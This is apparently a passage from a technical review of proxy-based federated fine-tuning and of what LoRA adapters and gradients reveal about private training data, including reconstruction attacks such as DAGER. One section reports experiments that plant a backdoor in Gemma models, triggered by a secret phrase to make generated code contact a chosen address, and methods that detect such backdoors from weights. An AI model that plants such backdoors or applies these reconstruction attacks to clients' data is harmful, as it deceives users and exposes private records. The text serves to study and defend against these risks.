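Here $u_i$ contains the weights going into neuron $i$ and $w_i$ the weights coming out, $b_i$ and $b'$ are constant terms, and gelu is a nonlinear function that passes positive numbers nearly unchanged and pushes negative ones towards zero. Since each neuron adds its own term, the owner can delete one without rearranging the others. Peng and colleagues rank the neurons by saliency, the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares) of all the weights attached to a neuron:

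$$\text{Saliency}(i) = \sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{d} \left(u_{ij}^2 + w_{ij}^2\right)}$$

Compression removes the 75% of neurons with the lowest saliency in each layer except the first and last, which stay whole. In BERT-base, a language model with 12 layers, this leaves 768 of the 3,072 neurons in each thinned layer and halves the layer's weights. The compressed model keeps about 58% of the weights in the full model's Transformer layers.

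#### Aligning the proxy with the full model

Before the clients start, the owner distils the proxy on public text. Let $O_j^{(i)}$ be the output of layer $i$ in the full model for example $j$, and let $W_1^{(i)}$ and $W_2^{(i)}$ be the two weight matrices in that layer's feed-forward part. A prime marks the same quantity in the proxy. With $L$ layers and $M$ examples, the loss is

$$L_{KD} = \frac{1}{LM} \sum_{i=1}^{L} \left( \sum_{j=1}^{M} \left\| O_j^{(i)} - O_j'^{(i)} \right\|^2 + \mu \left\| W_1^{(i)} W_2^{(i)} - W_1'^{(i)} W_2'^{(i)} \right\|^2 \right)$$

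The first term makes each layer of the proxy produce the same output as its counterpart. The second compares the weights directly, and $\mu$ sets how much it counts. Pruning gives the matrices different shapes, but both products are $d \times d$, so the owner can subtract one from the other.

The clients then train LoRA modules in the attention parts and leave the feed-forward parts alone. Every 10 rounds, the owner distils the proxy again, this time changing only half of the feed-forward neurons. The public text differs from the clients' records, and realigning every neuron could undo what the proxy has learned from those records. Peng and colleagues therefore choose the neurons that do least on the clients' data. For neuron $k$ in a given layer, they compute the average percentage of zeros among its outputs $O_{jkl}$ over a client's $M$ records with $S$ tokens each:

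$$\text{APoZ}_k = \frac{1}{MS} \sum_{j=1}^{M} \sum_{l=1}^{S} \mathbb{1}\left[O_{jkl} = 0\right]$$

This measure suits networks in which neurons output exactly zero for every negative input. The gelu function hardly ever gives an exact zero, so the formula as printed would count only inputs so negative that the output rounds to zero. The selection also depends on which neurons are idle on the clients' records, so each client has to reveal information about them to the server in addition to its adapter. Peng and colleagues do not test how much this reveals.

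#### What the theorems prove

Peng and colleagues give two theorems to justify the alignment. The first concerns the trainable parameters $x$. Let $f$ be the full model's loss and $f'$ the proxy's, and let $\delta = \nabla f' - \nabla f$ be the error in the gradient. Suppose that both losses are convex and differentiable, that their gradients change at a limited rate (at most $L_1$ times as fast as $x$ in the case of $f$), and that the step size $\eta$ is at most $1/L_1$. If

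$$\|\delta\|^2 < \tfrac{1}{2}\|\nabla f\|^2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \eta \sum_{i=1}^{k} \|\delta^{(i)}\|^2 \le \sum_{i=1}^{k} \left\langle \delta^{(i)}, x^{(i)} - x^* \right\rangle,$$

where $x^*$ is the best possible setting, then after $k$ steps

$$f(x^{(k)}) - f(x^*) \le \frac{\|x^{(0)} - x^*\|^2}{2\eta k}.$$

Gradient descent would have the same guarantee with the full model's gradients. But the theorem assumes that the loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, and a Transformer's loss is not. Even in a model with a single weight, LoRA's product $BA$ makes the loss non-convex. The theorem therefore does not cover any model in the paper.

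The second of the two inequalities is also stranger than it looks. A step moves $x$ by $-\eta(\nabla f + \delta)$, so a positive value of $\langle \delta, x - x^* \rangle$ means that the error pushes $x$ towards the optimum. The theorem thus requires the errors to be helpful on balance, and making them smaller by distillation does not ensure this. Nobody can check the condition during training either, because it involves the unknown $x^*$. (The published proof drops a cross term when it expands a square. Restoring the term still leaves a condition that the errors point towards the optimum overall.)

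The second theorem applies to a Transformer layer with a single attention head and no nonlinear functions or residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. If the products $W_1W_2$ and $W_1'W_2'$ of two such layers differ by at most $\epsilon_1$ in squared norm, and their outputs by at most $\epsilon_2$, then the gradients for the attention matrices differ by at most $K_1\epsilon_1 + K_2\epsilon_2$. The distillation loss therefore reduces both differences. However, the bound gives little indication of how large the error will be, because the constants grow with the sixth power of the input's size. Also, in a real layer, two feed-forward parts with the same product $W_1W_2$ can compute different functions, because gelu is applied between the two matrices.

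#### How it performed

The experiments are better evidence than the theorems. Peng and colleagues simulated 100 clients and 500 rounds, with 10 randomly chosen clients training in each round. They compared FedPFT with FedOT and with LoRA on the full model. Their version of FedOT had two trainable layers at each end of the model and compressed the eight in between into three, which gave both proxies the same size. All three methods trained the same number of parameters. The table shows the accuracy when every client had a similar mix of data:

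| Model and test | FedOT | FedPFT | Full model on every client |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT, SST-2 (sentiment of film reviews) | 90.4 | 91.6 | 91.6 |
| BERT, QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 83.9 | 87.5 | 88.4 |
| BERT, QQP (do two questions mean the same?) | 81.6 | 86.3 | 87.8 |
| RoBERTa, QNLI | 85.3 | 88.7 | 90.8 |
| ViT, CIFAR-100 (images) | 81.1 | 85.5 | 89.3 |

On QNLI with BERT, FedPFT recovered 3.6 of the 4.5 points that FedOT had lost. The validation set has 5,463 examples, so chance would rarely produce a difference of that size. The lead on SST-2 is less certain because its validation set has only 873 examples. FedPFT also learned faster. On QNLI it reached FedOT's final accuracy in 31 rounds, compared with 128 for FedOT and six for clients with the full model. When the clients' data differed more, all three methods lost a point or two on QNLI with BERT but kept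 the same order.

Peng and colleagues then switched off parts of the method, again on QNLI:

| Variant | BERT | RoBERTa |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No distillation at all | 83.0 | 78.9 |
| Distillation during training only | 84.3 | 85.5 |
| Distillation before training only | 86.9 | 86.7 |
| Both | 87.5 | 88.7 |

Thinning every layer is not enough on its own, because FedPFT without distillation did worse than FedOT. When both methods distilled only at the start, FedPFT's thinned proxy beat FedOT by three points on BERT and 1.4 on RoBERTa, so keeping all the layers does help. Realignment during training added two more points on RoBERTa and 0.6 on BERT, though the BERT gain is too small to be sure of.

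All of these models are small by current standards and free to download. BERT-base and RoBERTa-base each have little more than 100 million parameters, and a hospital could fully fine-tune either one on a single graphics card. The experiments show that a thinned proxy can work, but they do not cover the large private models whose owners would have a reason to use one. Peng and colleagues leave larger models to future work.

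### FedBiOT and FedProxy

In *FedBiOT*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2024) moved to LLaMA-2-7B, a language model with 6.7 billion parameters and 32 layers. They made only the last two or four layers trainable, although Xiao and colleagues had found that training layers at both ends worked much better. Wu and colleagues did this so that gradients would not have to travel back through the whole proxy, which cut the client's computation from 10.3 to 5.5 billion operations per token.

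Their main addition is to update the emulator in every round. Each client minimises its ordinary loss plus a penalty for moving far from the parameters it received. The server averages the clients' updates, then distils the emulator on public data to make its output match that of the original middle part, and to make the proxy's final predictions match the full model's when both have the current trained layers. This is a bi-level optimisation problem, in which the solution for the best emulator is a constraint in the problem of finding the best trainable layers. Sending the new emulator parameters to the clients each round raises traffic from 4.2 MB to 14.7 MB per client.

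On GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they counted correct answers out of 1,319:

| Method | 20% of middle layers dropped | 50% dropped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untuned LLaMA-2-7B | 177 | 177 |
| FedOT, after plug-in | 134 | 99 |
| FedBiOT with four trainable layers, after plug-in | 201 | 185 |
| FedBiOT with four trainable layers, proxy only | 45 | 24 |

FedOT made the model worse at mathematics. FedBiOT improved it slightly, with 24 more correct answers using the larger emulator and eight more using the smaller one. On programming tasks, FedBiOT beat FedOT in all four languages. In Java, for example, FedBiOT scored 12.9% and FedOT 6.3% with a fifth of the middle layers dropped.

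The weak proxy benefits the owner but creates a problem for clients after training. Wu and colleagues suggest that clients use the proxy for sensitive inputs and the owner's plugged-in model for everything else. Nearly all of a hospital's inputs are sensitive, so it would have to choose between using a proxy that solves 3% of the problems and sending patient records to the owner, which it joined the federation to avoid. Xiao and colleagues also leave privacy during use to other techniques, such as computing on encrypted inputs.

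*FedSODA* (2025) kept the division between trainable layers and emulator but cut traffic by an average of 70.6% compared with FedBiOT. On LLaMA3-8B, Qwen2-7B and Mistral-7B, it performed about as well as tuning the full model.

FedProxy, which Fan and colleagues published in April 2026, abandons that division. The client receives a smaller model and trains LoRA modules throughout it. To decide which layers to keep, the owner runs public text through the full model and gives each layer a Block Influence score:

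$$BI_i = 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[\cos(X_i, X_{i+1})\right]$$

$X_i$ and $X_{i+1}$ are the vectors for a token before and after layer $i$. If the layer hardly changes the vector's direction, the cosine is near 1 and the score is near 0, so the owner drops the layer. After training, the owner copies the proxy's layers over the corresponding layers of the full model and leaves the rest unchanged.

FedProxy also changes how the server combines updates, because clients with different tasks can change a parameter in opposite directions. For each parameter, the server computes a conflict score, which is one minus the absolute value of the average sign of the clients' changes. If three of four clients raise a parameter and one lowers it, the average sign is 0.5 and so is the score. In the next round, a penalty discourages clients from changing parameters with high scores. When the server merges the updates,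 it keeps less from clients that differ greatly from the rest and averages only the changes that agree with the dominant sign.

Fan and colleagues tested the method with four clients that each had part of the same dataset, and with half of the model's layers removed. The scores are average accuracies over four question-answering sets (QA) and four GLUE tasks:

| Method | LLaMA2-7B, QA | LLaMA2-7B, GLUE | Mistral-7B, QA | Mistral-7B, GLUE |
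| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untuned model | 46.0 | 54.9 | 60.2 | 72.9 |
| FedOT | 47.7 | 58.3 | 61.9 | 73.8 |
| FedBiOT | 46.4 | 64.3 | 60.9 | 74.1 |
| FedProxy | 59.4 | 80.4 | 66.9 | 84.5 |
| Full model, tuned on pooled data | 65.9 | 88.6 | 69.4 | 90.7 |

FedOT and FedBiOT barely improved on the untuned model in three of the four columns, and FedBiOT did not consistently beat FedOT. FedProxy improved far more but still did worse than tuning on pooled data. It also sends four times as many parameters per round as FedOT.

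FedProxy's new merging rules account for little of its improvement over FedOT. In a harder test with eight clients and eight different datasets, FedProxy averaged 69.8 with LLaMA2-7B, compared with 53.4 for FedOT. FedProxy still reached 68.1 with plain FedAvg instead of the new rules, so the rules account for 1.7 of the 16.4 points.

Training more parameters does not seem to explain FedProxy's advantage either. Fan and colleagues repeated the four-client test, letting FedOT's clients train the emulator as well as the outer layers. With LLaMA2-7B, this version averaged 53.1 across all tasks, compared with 53.0 for ordinary FedOT and 69.9 for FedProxy. They conclude that FedProxy's gain comes from the proxy's design, because clients tune one integrated model instead of outer layers joined to a separate emulator.

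The plug-in step loses some of what the proxy has learned. On the GLUE tasks, the tuned LLaMA2-7B proxy scored 86.0 alone, but the full model scored only 80.4 after plug-in. This fails the condition that the client should need the owner's model. The loss was largest on MNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The plugged-in model scored 62.1 on it with half the layers removed and 86.0 with 30% removed. With 70% removed, the average over all tasks was only about six points above the untuned model.

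Fan and colleagues also tried *proxy tuning*, which leaves the full model's weights unchanged. For each token the full model predicts, the owner also runs the tuned and untuned proxies and adds the difference between their scores to the full model's scores. With half the layers removed from the proxy, this raised LLaMA2-7B's GLUE average from 80.4 to 87.3 but lowered its question-answering average from 59.4 to 56.7. Each prediction also takes more computation, because the owner has to run three models.

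### The other FedPFT

*Parametric Feature Transfer* (Beitollahi, Bie and colleagues, 2024) also uses the abbreviation FedPFT, but for a different method, which trains an image classifier with a single message from each client. This method has no proxy model and does not protect the base model, which every client must have.

Each client runs its images through a public model such as CLIP, which turns every image into a feature vector. For each class of image, the client then fits a *Gaussian mixture* to the vectors. This is a weighted sum of bell-shaped distributions, each with its own mean $\mu_k$ and covariance $\Sigma_k$:

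$$g = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k\, \mathcal{N}(\mu_k, \Sigma_k)$$

The client sends the weights $\pi_k$, the means and the covariances. The server draws as many artificial feature vectors from the mixtures as the client had images, and trains a simple classifier on them. On Caltech101, a set of labelled photographs, the classifier reached 94.8% accuracy with 50 clients, compared with 95.4% when the server had the real features.

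The server therefore learns which classes a client has, how many images are in each, and where their features lie. Beitollahi and colleagues tested whether an attacker could recover the images from this information. The attacker trained an image generator on pairs of features and images from CIFAR-10's training set, then tried to reconstruct images from the test set. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the best 1% of reconstructions scored 0.535 when made from real feature vectors and 0.508 when made from features drawn from the mixtures. Picking the most similar training image scored 0.500, so the mixtures revealed almost nothing about individual images in this test.

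But the attacked data had about 900 images per class, and a mean over that many images reveals little about any one of them. If a client has only one image of a class, the mean is that image's exact feature vector, and the same attack could partly reconstruct images from such vectors. Small classes are common in federated data. Caltech101 has about 60 training images per class, and Beitollahi and colleagues divided them unevenly among the 50 clients.

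They also offer a version with differential privacy, which adds Gaussian noise to the means and covariances. With $\varepsilon = 1$, this lowered accuracy on Caltech101 from 93.5% to 86.4% for mixtures with a single component. However, they set $\delta$ to one divided by the number of images in the class. For a class with one image, $\delta$ is 1, and the guarantee holds even if the client reveals the image.

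## The case that adapters carry private information

People who hold the third view point out that an adapter trained on a hospital's discharge letters makes the model better at discharge letters, so its parameters must depend on what the letters contain. They argue that anyone who understands that dependence well enough can work out at least part of the letters from the parameters. This reasoning doesn't show how much someone who receives the adapter can recover, or whether that information is about the patients as a group or one patient's record, so experiments have to establish both.

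### Data, representations and parameters

*Grounding Foundation Models through Federated Transfer Learning* (Kang, Fan and colleagues, 2023) sorts what parties can transfer into three levels. *Data-level knowledge* is original or synthetic examples, and prompts. *Representation-level knowledge* is the intermediate results of training, such as the vectors inside a model, its output scores and its gradients. *Model-level knowledge* is the parameters themselves. A FedSGD client therefore sends representation-level knowledge (gradients), a FedAvg client sends model-level knowledge (parameters), and neither sends data.

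Parameters can reveal the same information as gradients, since the parameters from a one-step FedAvg client reveal its gradient, so these levels are not a reliable ranking of privacy. Kang and colleagues, some of whom also built FATE-LLM, do not rely on the levels for protection. They require systems to protect intermediate results and to avoid sending private data or models in plain text.

### How the input gets into the update

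The gradient of a LoRA module shows where the dependence comes from. Let $x$ be the vector that enters an adapted layer for one token. The layer computes

$$h = Wx + BAx$$

Let $d$ be the error signal, a vector with one number for each entry of $h$, showing how the loss would change if that entry moved slightly. (Elsewhere $d$ is a dimension.) Small changes $\Delta B$ and $\Delta A$ change the loss by $d^\top(\Delta B\,Ax + B\,\Delta A\,x)$, so the two gradients are

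$$\nabla_B F = d\,(Ax)^\top \qquad\qquad \nabla_A F = (B^\top d)\,x^\top$$

Every row of the second gradient is a multiple of $x$, the private input.

Suppose a layer has two inputs, two outputs and rank 1, and let $x = (2, 1)$, $A = (1, 1)$, $B = (0, 0)$ and $d = (0.5, -1)$. At the first step $Ax = 3$, so the gradient for $B$ is $3d = (1.5, -3)$. The gradient for $A$ is zero because $B$ is zero. The server receives $(1.5, -3)$, which is consistent with both $Ax = 3$ and $d = (0.5, -1)$, and $Ax = 1$ and $d = (1.5, -3)$. The gradient therefore reveals $Ax$ only up to scale, which at rank 1 is almost no information. At rank 8, $Ax$ has eight entries and the gradient reveals the ratios between them, which still leaves most of a 4,096-entry input undetermined.

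The step changes $B$ to $(-0.15, 0.3)$. If $d$ stays the same, then at the second step $B^\top d = -0.075 - 0.3 = -0.375$, and the gradient for $A$ is

$$-0.375 \times (2, 1) = (-0.75, -0.375)$$

The server doesn't have the factor $-0.375$, but it can work out that the gradient's first entry is twice the second, as in $x$. In real training $d$ would change after the first step because the layer's output has changed, but this alters only the factor in front of $x$. Unless that factor is zero, the gradient still points along the input, so starting $B$ at zero protects the input for only one step.

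For text, the direction of $x$ may be enough to identify the token. At the start of the model, $x$ comes from one of a few tens of thousands of known token vectors, and the server can look for the one that has the same direction. Deeper in the model, $x$ also depends on the surrounding text, so the server has no fixed list to compare it with.

A real batch contains many tokens, and the client adds up their gradients:

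$$\nabla_A F = \sum_i (B^\top d_i)\, x_i^\top$$

Suppose the second step of the example also includes the input $(0, 1)$ with error signal $(-1, 0.5)$. Its factor is $0.15 + 0.15 = 0.3$, so it adds $(0, 0.3)$ and the total is $(-0.75, -0.075)$. The entries now have a ratio of ten to one, which matches neither input. Averaging would halve both entries but leave the direction the same. A higher rank gives the server more information, because each of the $r$ rows is a different weighted sum of the same inputs. At rank 8, a sentence of 20 tokens produces eight weighted sums of 20 vectors. To recover whole examples, the server has to separate the inputs in these sums.

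Each training step adds another such mixture to $A$, so with plain gradient descent, each row of the total change in $A$ is a weighted sum of the inputs from all the steps. Most people use optimisers such as Adam, which rescale individual entries and make this relation inexact. An outsider also usually doesn't know the starting value of $A$. Researchers who study finished adapters therefore train many adapters on known data and use a classifier to learn which weight patterns go with which data, rather than trying to solve for the inputs.

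### How many examples the client used

In *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights* (2024), Salama, Kahana and colleagues fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion on sets of one to six pictures and found that smaller sets led to larger changes in the weights. They attribute this to overfitting, which happens faster with fewer pictures.

Their method, DSiRe, uses the *singular values* of each weight change. Any LoRA change can be written as

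$$BA = \sum_{k=1}^{r} \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top$$

where $u_k$ and $v_k$ are vectors of length 1 that give an output direction and an input direction, and the singular value $\sigma_k$ is the strength of that part of the change. The attacker first trains reference adapters on sets of known size. For each layer of the target adapter, DSiRe finds the reference adapter with the most similar singular values and counts its set size as one vote. The size with the most votes wins.

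Salama and colleagues trained 75 to 90 reference adapters on pictures of 15 subjects and tested DSiRe on adapters for 35 other subjects. Their baseline used only the norm of each layer's change, a single number for its overall size.

| Possible set sizes | DSiRe | Norm only | Guessing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 69.3% | 65.3% | 16.7% |
| 1, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | 86.1% | 85.3% | 16.7% |
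| 1, 50, 100, 500, 1,000 | 91.9% | 86.5% | 20.0% |

The norm alone does nearly as well in the first two ranges, so most of the signal there comes from how far the weights moved. Accuracy is higher in the wider ranges because the candidate sizes are further apart. DSiRe chooses from a short list of sizes and would not distinguish 43 pictures from 46.

DSiRe needs little reference data. In the middle range, references from a single subject gave about 80% accuracy. But accuracy fell to 59.7% when Salama and colleagues trained the target adapters with mirrored copies of the pictures, a common way to enlarge a small dataset. In FedAvg, the server usually has each client's example count already, because it weights the clients by that number. DSiRe is more useful to an outsider, who might use its estimate of the count to judge when a search for training records is complete.

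### What the examples show

Singular values give the strength of each part of the change, but a classifier also needs the directions to determine what the pictures show. The exchanged matrices do not give these directions in a consistent form, because different pairs of matrices can change the model in the same way. For any invertible $r \times r$ matrix $R$, the pair $BR$ and $R^{-1}A$ has the same product as $B$ and $A$. In the toy example, $B = (-0.15, 0.3)$ with $A = (1, 1)$ makes the same change as $B = (-0.075, 0.15)$ with $A = (2, 2)$.

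Putterman, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning on LoRAs*, built a classifier called GL-net that avoids this problem. It first shrinks the long sides of $A$ and $B$ with learned matrices and then multiplies the two together, which cancels $R$. They tested it on three collections of adapters:

- 3,900 adapters for Stable Diffusion, each trained on 21 photographs of one celebrity. The classifier had to predict five yes-or-no attributes, such as facial hair.
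- 2,046 adapters for the same model, each trained on some of ten kinds of object. The classifier had to predict which kinds, and in a separate test how many.
- 2,000 adapters for Qwen2-1.5B, a small language model, each trained on science questions from a random selection of 19 sources. The classifier had to predict which sources.

The table shows the accuracy on adapters that the classifiers had not seen, in per cent:

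| What the classifier reads | Person's attributes | Kinds of object | Number of kinds | Text sources |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw $A$ and $B$ | 72.4 | 49.6 | 20.9 | 51.6 |
| Singular values of $BA$ | 77.3 | 65.6 | 73.1 | 55.1 |
| Full product $BA$ | 89.1 | 88.9 | 31.6 | 62.5 |
| GL-net | 91.3 | 90.4 | 46.8 | 60.5 |

The 72.4% in the first row probably does not reflect any ability to read faces. That network had almost the same loss on its training adapters as on new ones, and its accuracy did not vary between runs, as one would expect if it always gave the more common answer. GL-net's 91.3% is therefore still a large gain, about 19 points above always giving that answer. Singular values work best for counting the kinds of object but are poor for identifying them. Text sources are much harder to infer than picture contents, and the best classifier for them beats a coin toss by only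 about 12 points.

Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, deal with the ambiguity before the classifier sees the weights. They split each layer's change into its parts $\sigma_k u_k v_k^\top$, which are the same for every equivalent pair $A$ and $B$ apart from details such as signs. A Transformer then reads each part as one token. They measured how well it could rank adapters by attribute, with the AUROC (the AUC of the earlier membership tests) in per cent, where 50 is guessing:

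| Training data of each adapter | Adapters | W2T | GL-net | Best classifier on raw $A$ and $B$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 21 photographs of one person (40 attributes) | 10,177 | 89.6 | 89.5 | 60.7 |
| One photograph of a bird (312 attributes) | 11,788 | 73.7 | 69.8 | 50.4 |
| One short text (28 emotions) | 20,000 | 61.3 | 47.8 | 51.8 |

W2T hardly improves on GL-net for people, but it does better on birds and is the only method clearly above guessing on texts. The low score for texts may partly come from how briefly Han and colleagues trained those adapters. They made one to four passes over a single text, so each adapter was trained for only one to four steps, compared with 100 to 250 for the bird adapters. After one step, an adapter still has its original $A$, as in the toy example. An adapter trained longer on one text might reveal more about it.

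Han and colleagues also predicted how well an adapter performs without running the model. They trained 10,000 adapters on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, under varied training settings. W2T predicted each adapter's test accuracy with an average error of 0.32 percentage points, compared with 0.43 for GL-net and 1.29 for a plain network on the raw matrices. An adapter's predicted accuracy reveals little about the records, but it could help a thief decide which adapters to copy.

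*Adapters as Data* (Grävinghoff, Wehmeyer and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that classifiers can detect patterns in adapter weights that affect what the model does, not just traces that have no effect. The researchers used 8,192 adapters from a public collection of about 65,000, each trained to make an image generator draw one synthetic face. With a linear fit to the raw weights, they found a direction that separates the adapters for bald people, who make up only 2.5% of the faces in the collection, from the rest. When they moved an adapter along this direction, the hairline of the generated face receded until the hair was gone, while the skin tone and expression stayed the same.

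They made similar edits in a compressed version of the weights. The edits for sex and glasses worked well, but one for an oval face hardly showed. The collection has about six adapters per face, and Grävinghoff and colleagues let adapters for the same face fall in both the training and test data, so their test scores for the directions may be somewhat too high.

### What field the documents come from

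Someone who receives a language-model adapter may want to know what kind of documents its owner has. Rane (2026), in *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes*, trained 36 adapters for Qwen3.5-0.8B, two on each of 18 public datasets. The datasets came from five fields: medicine, code, mathematics, non-English text and stories. Rane then tested whether a classifier could identify an adapter's field after training only on adapters from other datasets, so it could not succeed by recognising a dataset from its training.

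Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The classifier was right 42% of the time using statistics of the weights, 61% using the model's internal activations and 64% using the model's answers to 200 neutral prompts, such as "Describe your morning routine." Two adapters from the same dataset are not independent, so Rane also computed confidence intervals by resampling whole datasets. The interval for the weights runs from 19% to 64%, which includes the 20% expected from guessing. The lower bounds for activations and answers are both about 42%.

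The result for weights is weak evidence either way. Rane used only norms and singular values, and Putterman and colleagues' classifiers did poorly at naming objects when they too lacked the directions. These statistics also change with rank. Rane's classifier, trained on rank-16 adapters, labelled all five rank-64 adapters as medical, though only one was. The result for answers matters more in practice, because keeping the weights secret would not hide the field from someone who can use the adapted model.

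Recognising a known dataset was far easier. Given one adapter from each of the 18 datasets, a classifier using the weights matched all the remaining adapters to their datasets, whereas guessing would be right 5.6% of the time. It was also right every time when Rane trained a third adapter per dataset on a fresh sample, which for 15 of the datasets shared few examples with the first. The adapters therefore reflect the general character of the dataset, and a receiver with a list of likely datasets could use them to identify the right one.

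### A reviewer that found nothing in the adapters

In one experiment, an attempt to work out what adapters had learned by reading their weights failed completely. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, trained copies of Gemma 3, a 270-million-parameter model, to have a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour triggered by a secret phrase. When a request for code contained the phrase, the model wrote code that contacted a web address ending in ".invalid" instead of ".test". The model learned this from planted examples that made up 4% to 22% of the training data, so finding the backdoor in the weights means recovering part of that data's content.

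A script wrote a one-page summary of each weight change, listing the tokens that the change affects most. GPT-6 Astra, a large language model, read each page and judged whether the change did anything suspicious. Among fully fine-tuned models, it flagged 40 of the 47 with the backdoor and 7 of the 320 clean ones. It flagged none of the 48 LoRA adapters that had the backdoor.

Those adapters had still learned the rule. The same reviewer flagged 41 of them when the page compared the original and tuned models' predictions on six ordinary tasks. The failure came largely from the design of the first page. One of its two tables was empty because it covered changes to the last layer's feed-forward part, which the adapters did not touch. The other listed a form of the word "invalid" for only seven of the 48 adapters. The page also included no norms or other measures of size. Bulut writes that the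 result does not show that adapters are unreadable.

Other researchers have detected backdoors from adapter weights. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) computed five statistics of the singular values for each of four kinds of attention matrix and trained a simple classifier on the resulting 20 numbers. The classifier labeled every test adapter correctly in three families of language models. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), norm statistics alone separated backdoored adapters from clean ones in one collection.

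Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues had labelled examples of both kinds of adapter to give their classifier, while Bulut's reviewer had none and also had to describe the rule. Detecting that an adapter is unusual takes less information than saying what its training data contained, so a detector can be perfect even when a reviewer can't read the contents. Neither result settles how much text a better method could recover.

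### Group properties and single records

Nearly everything that these methods read from adapters describes the size, content or field of the training set as a whole. Such facts can be sensitive without identifying anyone. A drug company may strongly object to competitors learning which family of proteins it has been measuring, while a hospital may not mind others learning that it trained on cancer letters, since its website already says that it treats cancer.

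Differential privacy does not protect facts of this kind, because taking one letter out of ten thousand leaves the rest about cancer. Kang and colleagues also describe a measure, *Bayesian privacy leakage*, that does count them. It compares what an attacker believes about a client's data before and after seeing what the client sends:

$$\epsilon_p = \sqrt{JS(P_A \,\|\, P_O)}$$

$P_O$ and $P_A$ are the attacker's probability distributions over possible datasets beforehand and afterwards, and $JS$ is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when they are the same. An adapter with strong differential privacy can still score high on this measure if the attacker had no idea what field the client works in. The drawback is that the score depends on what the attacker already believed, which the client can't know.

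When a training set is about one person, a property of the set, such as facial hair in the celebrity collections, is also a property of that person. A clinic that contributes data from its only patient with a rare disease is in a similar position. Han and colleagues' scores are lower for adapters trained on one photograph or one text than for those trained on 21 photographs, but the collections also differ in subject, labels and training time, so it is unclear how much the number of examples matters.

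The server in a federation is well placed to use these methods. It has the base model and usually knows the rank, the learning rate and the number of local steps, so it can train reference adapters the way its clients do. Other clients are worse placed, and none of these experiments tested the averaged adapters they receive.

All of these classifiers choose from answers that the attacker fixed in advance. An attacker can use them to learn that a bird in a photograph has a red wing, but not to reproduce the photograph. An attacker needs other methods to recover the wording of a letter or to tell whether a particular patient's letter was in the training data.

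## Can a server that follows the protocol rebuild training data?

An honest-but-curious server can rebuild whole batches of text from a client's update if the update covers few enough tokens. The token limit depends on the model's width or the adapter's rank, and much of the dispute is about whether real updates ever cover so few tokens. The server needs only each client's separate update, which it receives unless the clients use secure aggregation.

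### From matching gradients to testing tokens

Early attacks, such as the DLG attack that Zhang and colleagues ran against adapters, matched gradients. Gradient matching works poorly on text because, as the server adjusts its made-up input, it passes through vectors that correspond to no real token. LAMP, a 2022 refinement, adds a search over word order. As Wang and Li describe in *Data Reconstruction and Protection in Federated Learning for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, it adjusts the vectors for a while, then swaps and moves tokens, using a separate language model to favour versions that read like natural text.

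LAMP still failed on small batches. In *DAGER*, Petrov, Dimitrov and colleagues (2024) ran it against a fully fine-tuned GPT-2 on Rotten Tomatoes, a set of short film review excerpts. The ROUGE-1 score (overlap in single words) was 31.4 out of 100 when the client trained on one excerpt and 6.8 when it trained on eight.

Their own attack, DAGER, matches no gradients. It uses the fact that a model has a finite vocabulary, so the server can test every token in turn. As with LoRA's $A$, each token adds its input vector $x_i$ to the gradient, weighted by the entries of its error signal $d_i$:

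$$\nabla_W F = \sum_i d_i\, x_i^\top$$

The server only needs the *span* of the rows, which is the set of vectors that the rows can be combined to make. It doesn't have to separate the weighted sums in the rows, which it can't easily do.

Suppose a model represents each token with three numbers, and the client's text has two tokens, $(1, 0, 1)$ and $(0, 1, 1)$. If their error signals are $(2, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, the rows of the gradient are $(2, 1, 3)$ and $(1, -1, 0)$. In both rows the third number is the sum of the other two, and this is true of every vector in their span. If the vocabulary also contains $(1, 1, 0)$ and $(1, 1, 1)$, the server can rule both out because their third number is not the sum of the other two, which leaves only the client's two tokens.

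The test works if the batch has fewer tokens than the model's width (the number of entries in each token's vector) and the error signals are linearly independent. A wrong token's vector then has essentially no chance of lying exactly in the span. Because computers round numbers, the server accepts any token whose vector is within a small threshold distance of the span.

The server recovers sentences by repeating the test at the second layer. In GPT-2, the vector that enters this layer at a given position depends only on the token there and the ones before it. The server can therefore build a sentence one token at a time and drop each extension that fails the test. In one batch of 32 texts with 391 tokens, the first-layer test cut the possible opening tokens from about 50,000 to fewer than 300, and the second-layer test left only the correct 32. BERT is harder to attack because each vector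 depends on the whole sentence, so the server has to test complete sentences.

On GPT-2 (width 768), DAGER scored 98.0 on ROUGE-1 with 32 film excerpts and 2.8 with 64. On LLaMA-2-7B (width 4,096), it scored 99.7 with 128 excerpts. Larger models are thus easier to attack in this way, the opposite of what McMahan and colleagues expected. On BERT, DAGER scored 37.1 with only eight excerpts.

### Why a low rank blocks the test

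Those results are all for full fine-tuning. With LoRA, the server has the gradient for $A$, which has only $r$ rows. If the toy gradient had just the row $(2, 1, 3)$, its span would be a line containing neither of the client's tokens. So when a batch has more independent inputs than the rank, the server generally loses all of the tokens, not just the excess.

Petrov and colleagues therefore require the number of tokens to be less than the rank. They tested LoRA at rank 256 on LLaMA-3.1-8B with batches of four film excerpts, after three epochs of training so that $B$ was no longer zero. DAGER scored 94.8 on ROUGE-1 and 94.2 on ROUGE-2 (word pairs). At rank 8, this condition allows at most seven tokens, about a third of an average excerpt.

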